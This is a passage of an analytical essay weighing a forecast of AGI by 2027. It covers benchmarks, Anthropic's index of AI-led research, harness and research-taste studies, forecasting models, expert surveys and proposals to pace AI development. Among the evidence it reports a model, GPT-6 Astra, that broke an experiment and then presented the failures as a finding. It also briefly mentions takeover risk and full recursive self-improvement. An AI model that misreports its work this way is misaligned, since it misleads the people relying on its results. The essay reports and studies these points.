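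Benaich states the first step almost in these words. His version of the second is weaker, since he expects "many of today's weaknesses to be learned away" and gives no date. "Many" is a problem for the argument because his 2025 definition covers all valuable tasks. The third and fourth steps start from facts he reports but add conclusions he doesn't draw, and the fifth is the forecast itself.

### Benchmarks near their ceilings

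A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benaich observes that in mathematics, science and coding, models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Benaich cites, reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

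A score near the ceiling proves that a model can do the benchmark's tasks, which may be a narrow selection. The software vendor MindStudio reports that the team behind ARC-AGI-3 called Astra's result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it didn't prove general intelligence. OpenAI's chart also exaggerates how quickly models improved, because OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models worked under less favourable conditions. On some benchmarks, scores are still far from the maximum. Astra scored about 58 percent on Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of long, messy command-line jobs, up from 37 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

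Benchmark scores can rise faster than models' usefulness for several reasons. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers tend to pick tasks they can grade easily, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. Designers also often calibrate a benchmark to separate new models from old ones, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs at human level.

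The falling price of AI also helps Benaich's case under definitions of AGI that limit cost, such as LEAP's. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that reaching a fixed benchmark score has become 47 percent cheaper each quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteen times cheaper each year. At that rate, a system that cost thirteen times as much as a person in late 2026 would cost about the same as the person a year later.

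### AI research at Anthropic

As evidence for the third step, Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured research and development on models in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how much AI research AI itself performs. "Led" means level AL4 on the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working entirely without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. People at Anthropic still set the tasks. None of the measured work reached AL5, though more than 90 percent of it involved at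 least collaboration between people and AI.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, then had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to each kind of work. A separate Claude model assigned the ratings. An AI model may overrate work by a model from the same family, and Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

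Even accurate ratings could mislead, because the index measures the share of work that Claude leads, which could jump after a small improvement in its abilities. For example, Claude might already have been doing most of the labour on many tasks in February but needed a person's help at one or two points. If it could manage those points alone by August, it would then count as leading those tasks. The index also doesn't measure how important the work is, and the three-quarters that Claude didn't lead may include the decisions on which progress depends.

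Claude's share of the work also wouldn't reach 100 percent in 2027 if it kept growing at the same rate. Another 25 percentage points every six months would bring it to about 76 percent in August 2027 and 100 percent in early 2028, with people still choosing the tasks. The share could grow faster, since two data points are too few to show how the growth rate is changing.

Evidence of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models would be more useful for the argument about speed. METR, which had privileged access to the company, estimated that it improves them about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At that pace, the roughly fifteen months from Benaich's forecast to the end of 2027 would bring as much progress as thirty months at the 2025 pace. Nobody knows whether that is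 enough for AGI. The estimate is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Better tools for the same model

Benaich supports the second step with a coding study of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers changed the model's tools, context and feedback but not its weights, and its success rate rose from 52.5 to 65.5 percent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Benaich grants that GLM-5.1 is an older model but says "the principle holds."

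A model's harness is the software around it that controls what input the model receives and which tools it can use. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, got an even larger effect with a harness that shortened old tool results as the model's memory filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same changes helped three other models. But Lewis gave the models a very small working memory and only eight minutes per task, conditions in which these changes should help most.

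The principle looks weaker for newer models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, barely changed across three harnesses on 642 tasks. The accuracy of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also barely changed, and the only significant difference between two harnesses was 1.7 percentage points. A third model, Inkling, did lose 5.8 to 7.5 points with the worst harness. The harness had a much larger effect on Kimi K3's cost, since one harness needed half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per solved task as another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) discusses another experiment with a similar pattern, in which planning worked as "an accuracy scaffold for weaker models" and "a cost saver for stronger models". These results don't rule out large gains from a harness designed around one model's particular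 faults.

But even a large gain of this kind is poor evidence that weaknesses will be "learned away", because GLM-5.1 learned nothing in the study. The researchers got more out of abilities it already had. Their result is a good reason to think that benchmark scores understate what current models can do, but it is only weak evidence that a missing ability, such as forming lasting memories, will appear by the end of 2027.

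### Robots

Skild's robot model S1 performed unfamiliar tasks after seeing video demonstrations, again without any change to its weights. It scored 66 percent on the company's own measure of success at each step. A model with the same training data and computing power, but instructed in words, scored 9 percent. This shows that demonstrations can work much better than verbal instructions. The test didn't compare the robot with a person, and the score measures success at individual steps rather than the share of tasks completed.

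Benaich also describes work by Odyssey, a company he has invested in. Odyssey reports that its robot arms needed only tens of hours of demonstrations and could retry after failing to grip an object, although nobody had shown them how. Benaich concludes that physical AI "may need fewer demonstrations" than one might expect.

His comparison with GPT-2 would put capable robots well after 2027. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If robotics progressed at the same pace, its equivalent of GPT-4 would arrive in late 2030, and GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on the test of general intelligence by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Robotics may well move faster than language models did, since its researchers have better AI to help them. Still, the fourth step matters only if AGI includes manual work, and in that case these results give little support for 2027.

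### Benaich's own reservations

Benaich acknowledges in the essay that AI still has limits. He calls the leading models "spiky" and says their abilities can rise and fall between generations. He found Anthropic's Opus 5 worse than the earlier Opus 4.6, before Opus 5.5 made up the difference. He admires Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a project in which an agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments on a single chip overnight and keeps the changes that work. But he adds that "sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement remains to be demonstrated."

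Benaich next wants to see models show scientific taste, by which he means choosing experiments, recognising promising directions and knowing when to abandon a familiar approach. He thinks this may be hard to teach because models learn from published papers, which leave out failures and rejected alternatives.

Someone could believe all of this and still expect AGI within about a year. An AI system could match people at their work without building its own successor, so AGI doesn't require recursive improvement. Without it, progress would depend on human researchers with AI assistants, who have kept up a very high pace so far. AI abilities could also remain uneven, as long as the weakest ones improve enough.

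The 2025 definition does require scientific taste, because good researchers have it and employers pay them for it. The essay gives reasons to hope that AI will acquire it but hardly any evidence of how quickly that is happening.

### Research taste

Some of that evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which appeared in October. *TasteVal* tested AI models on eight research problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't decide the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had at least two of 24 human experts try each problem under the same limits, and used the best human attempt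 as the standard.

They measured taste by the computing time a researcher needed to reach a certain score. If the best expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

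This is strong evidence for Benaich's side. He had said agents still needed to learn to choose experiments, and here a model chose them more efficiently than the best of the experts who tried. Anthropic had already seen improvement in an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of the next step was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

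A second measure in TasteVal, the quality of the models' final results regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress on a research problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. An expert may spend the last twenty hours on a small gain, so a model that does slightly better can save many hours.

The problems were also unusually well defined, because the models could check their scores as they worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. But in ordinary research nobody supplies a score, and researchers have to work out how to measure success.

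None of the 540 final submissions by models in the test contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the human submissions did either. The experts mostly combined known methods, as the better models did. So the result doesn't show that AI is worse than people at inventing things, only that these problems didn't lead anyone to invent something in 40 hours.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of what to study, which is part of Benaich's forecast about an autonomous research team. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. It gave models a recent paper and asked for small experiments that might open a new direction. Most of the proposals were sound, but few met that goal. Most tested the paper or extended it in ways that would occur to many researchers. The study had no human baseline, however, and many working scientists might have done no better.

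Jaffe and Sherburn also converted their three-month trend to the terms of a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and put it into that model. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Because superintelligence is more demanding than AGI, the result is consistent with AGI in 2027 but doesn't establish it.

### Open mathematical problems

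Benaich writes in the launch essay that AI is solving mathematical problems that had resisted professional researchers, and that Epoch AI's collection of open problems records nine solutions, four by AI alone and five by people and AI together. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. Solving a problem that experts couldn't solve usually takes new ideas or long chains of reasoning, and some judgement about which approach to pursue. Sceptics who expected AI to keep failing at such problems should hesitate to name any intellectual task that it can't learn by the end of 2027.

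The solutions are weaker evidence of generality than they seem, though, because a computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can let a model try thousands of approaches and reward the ones that work. No comparable check exists for whether a chart is clear or a job candidate is honest. Strength in mathematics doesn't even carry over fully to programming, which is also fairly easy to check. Jaeho Lee's Epoch AI data note, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's capability index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

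### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It gave six models 11 tasks from its researchers' normal work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

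The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it, so they weren't necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding. A competent research assistant would probably have noticed that the experiment was broken. Across the tasks, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgement.

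Newer models also failed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's capability index.

The test covers a few tasks at one research organisation, and the graders were judging possible replacements for themselves and their colleagues. Even so, it is better evidence about AGI than another benchmark on which AI already scores near the maximum, because it includes kinds of work that AI does badly. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. The average therefore leaves out some work that AI can already do, which makes the result less discouraging for Benaich than the headline suggests. The researchers expect AI to take over more tasks as it improves.

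Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He used AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He excluded physical work and dealing with other people, and acknowledged that this leaves out most actual jobs. A year of progress at the current pace could well be enough to meet that standard, which makes "AGI 2027" a reasonable bet. For the standard in Benaich's glossary, the most important evidence is how quickly AI is improving at the tasks it does worst, and the launch essay contains almost no evidence of this.

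## Forecasts that point to 2027 or 2028

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has published a detailed case for 2027, which Benaich's launch essay lacks. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, all within 2027. To prevent misunderstandings, they later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026 the group had moved its dates later still. Then, on 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them sharply earlier.

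### Four milestones

The group avoids a single threshold for AGI and forecasts a sequence of events:

- An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
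- Superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually all of those tasks.

The charts in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, which is a far higher bar than matching people. Those charts and the prediction "AGI 2027" therefore refer to different events.

In the November forecast, all the authors think SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by a substantial amount.

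### Task length, speed-up and revenue

Until the summer of 2026, the group's model relied on a measurement by METR called the time horizon. METR records how long programming tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters estimated the time horizon an automated coder would need and how quickly AI was approaching it.

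In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, changed both estimates. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. On a simple exponential trend, the first change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier, since a factor of three is roughly 1.6 doublings. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

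That August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged a serious weakness in the method. Nobody knows what task length would mean a company no longer needs programmers, or whether any length would. The update therefore added a second method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, and 2 means the work goes twice as fast. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

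Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the first number, and the evidence for it varies widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought that was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With everything else unchanged, the automated coder would arrive around May 2029 if the starting uplift is 1.2, and around September 2027, twenty months earlier, if it is 4.

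In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, and faster coding speeds up AI research. A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave similar dates. He found this somewhat encouraging, but it is weak confirmation because he supplied the estimates for all three. The authors admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

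Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland built the model together and had the same evidence, but their forecasts differed. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Why the dates moved in November

METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds more than anything else. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

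Lifland and his co-authors calculated from those two figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (Two to the power 0.8 is about 1.74.) This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Researchers also need chips to run their experiments, so a team that works twice as fast doesn't usually make discoveries twice as fast.

The August model had not expected this. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, it gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The authors then tried several ways to forecast SAR from the new evidence:

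| Method | Expected arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which better software alone is enough for runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
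| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several depend on data from one company, Anthropic, and on METR's interpretation of it. The first method still deserves particular attention because it reaches 2027 without assuming that progress will accelerate further.

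The February 2027 result is the most doubtful. Lifland and his colleagues obtained it by discarding more than nine-tenths of their simulations and using only the rest. The remaining simulations might predict the future well, or a fault in the model might affect them too. When the researchers also required the simulations to match a more modest speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

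METR's estimate is uncertain. Its figure for Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other laboratories' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as Lorica points out. If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

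Tadepalli (2026) makes a more basic objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but grew less comfortable with that position. The findings concern how quickly AI is automating AI research, while people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack data on how to run a hospital ward or settle a labour dispute, and might not be able to get it quickly. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

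This is a good objection to the 35 to 65 percent forecast but a much weaker one to the SAR forecast. The forecasts allow for some difficulty at that step, since they rate SAR as likely in 2027 but TED-AI as less certain.

The group also has a stake in the answer, because an early date makes its case for delay more urgent. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the November update calls for a pause. But the group's own *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) weakened that case by putting full coding automation about three to five years later than their earlier model had.

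### How "AI 2027" has held up

The group has also compared actual progress with its own scenario, which provides another way to forecast. It first estimated that progress was moving at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at 75 percent. By August 2026 its estimate was a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

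In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found large differences behind the average. "AI 2027" had predicted 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Progress in task length was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it was compared with their original graph or their model, which didn't match because the graph contained an error.

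The AI-driven speed-up of AI research was well behind schedule in February. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping, which left their figure for the end of 2025 about the same as their original figure for the start of the scenario. Nine months later, they concluded from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must be real, since AI improved a great deal in 2026. But such a large swing also shows how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up, which influences the November forecast more than any other quantity.

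### From TED-AI to AGI

AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks must also match ordinary workers. So anyone who accepts the November forecast should give at least a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI, in the weaker sense of AI that matches people at intellectual work, will arrive by the end of 2027.

Those authors' views could imply a figure well above that minimum. How far above depends on how long AI takes to go from matching a typical worker to matching the best, which they don't forecast. Their SAR forecast can't be used to estimate this, because an AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be unable to do an accountant's job.

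The calculation supports Benaich more than anything in his launch essay does, but it doesn't establish that AGI will arrive in 2027. At 35 percent, TED-AI probably won't arrive by that date. The minimum also applies only to cognitive work. If AGI includes physical work such as plumbing, TED-AI doesn't guarantee it, and even for office work, "virtually all" tasks is slightly less than the "all" in Benaich's 2025 glossary.

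The forecast's dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, as its authors clarified in August. If there is a 20 percent chance that governments or companies slow AI down enough to rule out TED-AI in 2027, the 35 to 65 percent probability falls to 28 to 52 percent. Benaich's prediction has no such condition, so it comes true only if the technology advances fast enough and governments and companies don't slow it down too much.

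### Other forecasters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the AI Futures Project has moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, though "not so far under". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised not to see something close to SAR by the end of 2028. He bases these estimates on his own judgement rather than a model. He also complains that people learned little from METR's report that they couldn't have learned months earlier from Anthropic and OpenAI.

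Mowshowitz also warns that people use "timelines" for very different events. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, said in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. His statement concerns the risk of losing control, although it sounds like a forecast of AGI in 2027. Christiano could consider that risk serious and still think a takeover will probably not happen in that time.

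Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered this and other revisions for defence and government readers. The new date is later than Benaich's 2027, but if it is a median, Sentinel could still give 2027 a substantial chance. AGI in the weaker sense would also probably come before superhuman AI.

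### What the laboratories' leaders say

Leaders of AI companies can see models that outsiders can't, so their forecasts are worth hearing. But they also raise money based on what those models might do.

The most recent dated forecast from one of them came in October 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That means between late 2028 and late 2029, so most of his range falls after 2028. In May he had said AGI might be as little as four years away, so his forecast has moved earlier by at least several months. He would presumably give an earlier date under a less strict standard for AGI.

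Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, according to a January 2025 *Wall Street Journal* item cited in "AI 2027". That is closer to the claim etnet attributed to Benaich than Amodei's latest warning, from 30 November 2026, which is about recursive self-improvement (RSI) and gives no year for it. In the passage, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei distinguishes the everyday use of AI in research from "full RSI", in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but "may be capable of it in the near future", and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try.

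OpenAI has been vaguer about timing. In response to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by AI company employees, it said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatures, states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but gives no year either.

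Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, made the much bolder prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as missed, along with one prediction each by Amodei and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its sample probably makes the leaders look worse at forecasting than they are.

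Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while AI experts and skilled forecasters had expected too little. As a rule of thumb, he says, what the leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months. That is a good reason not to dismiss Hassabis's forecast, though it also suggests that his date is more likely to prove too early than too late.

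The table puts these forecasts next to Benaich's. A dash means that the forecaster attached no probability to the date.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Method | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65%, without a deliberate slowdown | Model and trends | Campaigns for a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Judgement | Argues that the world needs more time |
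| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | — | Forecasters' judgement | Warns of catastrophes |
| Hassabis | AGI, strictly defined | Late 2028 to late 2029 | — | Judgement, with inside knowledge | Runs a leading laboratory |
| Amodei | Full recursive self-improvement | "Near future" | — | Judgement, with inside knowledge | Runs a leading laboratory |
| Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 | — | Speed of recent progress | Invests in AI companies |

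### What a deliberate delay could change

The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on nobody slowing AI down, which is now less certain. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to pace itself, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

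Anthropic has since acted on it. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable models for 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much.

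They were probably right about that. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods during the delay.

The 14-day wait would slow progress more, though it sounds less impressive, if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated, because it applies to each new model. Lifland's model gives a median delay of about two weeks for SAR and four weeks for TED-AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found a 37-day delay for superintelligence. They explain that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström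 is scathing about the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway progress from the most dangerous systems. Even if all work stopped during every wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland calculates that this would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. If TED-AI would otherwise arrive on 1 October 2027, it would arrive between mid-January and March 2028 under this rule, but still in 2027 under Anthropic's current 14-day wait.

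Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement during the pause, which could last for years. The employees who signed the open letter point out that the world still lacks the technical and political tools for this, and they asked the US government to help develop them.

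## Forecasts that put AGI later, and doubts about dating it

LEAP, the panel of experts and skilled forecasters, puts AGI more than two decades later than Benaich does. Its members made their forecasts from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in the panel's eighth survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these forecasts and gives the full definition of AGI, which is stricter than Lee's summary suggests. The AI system must be commercially available, and it must beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit Lee describes.

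The word "every" has much the same effect as "all" in Benaich's 2025 glossary. The definition is more lenient in one respect, because it compares AI with how well people worked in 2025, so professionals who improve by using AI don't raise the standard it has to meet.

### What the panel's answers imply for 2027

The institute asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that will happen if it does. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050. The superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, answered 80 percent and 2047.

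The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance, so they put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent. Assuming arrival this century, they also gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, or 20 and 60 percent overall. A straight line between the overall figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 50 percent around 2057, which is a fairer date than 2050 to compare with other people's medians.

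All these products are approximate, because the institute published the median answer to each question rather than the median of each person's combined answer. Suppose three experts give AGI this century a 100, 80 and 20 percent chance, and put the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it comes at all, at 10, 50 and 90 percent. The medians, 80 and 50 percent, multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' own combined chances are 10, 40 and 18 percent, with a median of 18. The error disappears if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. Real experts are probably closer to that pattern than to the example, so 40 percent is a reasonable estimate.

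The survey gives only a rough indication for 2027. If the 20 percent chance by 2039 were spread evenly over the period, 2 or 3 percentage points of it would fall before 2028. If the chance instead rose from year to year, even less would fall before then.

The panelists were also forecasting their own future opinion. An expert who expected AI to meet the definition in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it had, should have answered 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that respondents to an earlier wave probably confused what the panel will later conclude with what will happen, though the two questions can have different correct answers. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. In the eighth survey, this problem could plausibly move the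 date by a few years, but hardly by twenty.

### How well LEAP has kept up

The survey predates the results of summer and autumn 2026. The institute's reports on the next two waves list no new question about the date of AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on models. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers topics such as life expectancy and economic growth under different speeds of AI progress.

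The panel would probably give earlier dates now. Its experts expected AI to complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the progress the experts expected by December had already happened.

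Todd, who sits on the panel, gives other examples. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The actual score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

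These are large errors, but they concern mathematics, software and revenue, where progress has been fastest. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges. LEAP's definition of AGI depends on the occupation in which AI does worst, so a panel whose forecasts for mathematics were years too late could still be roughly right about that occupation.

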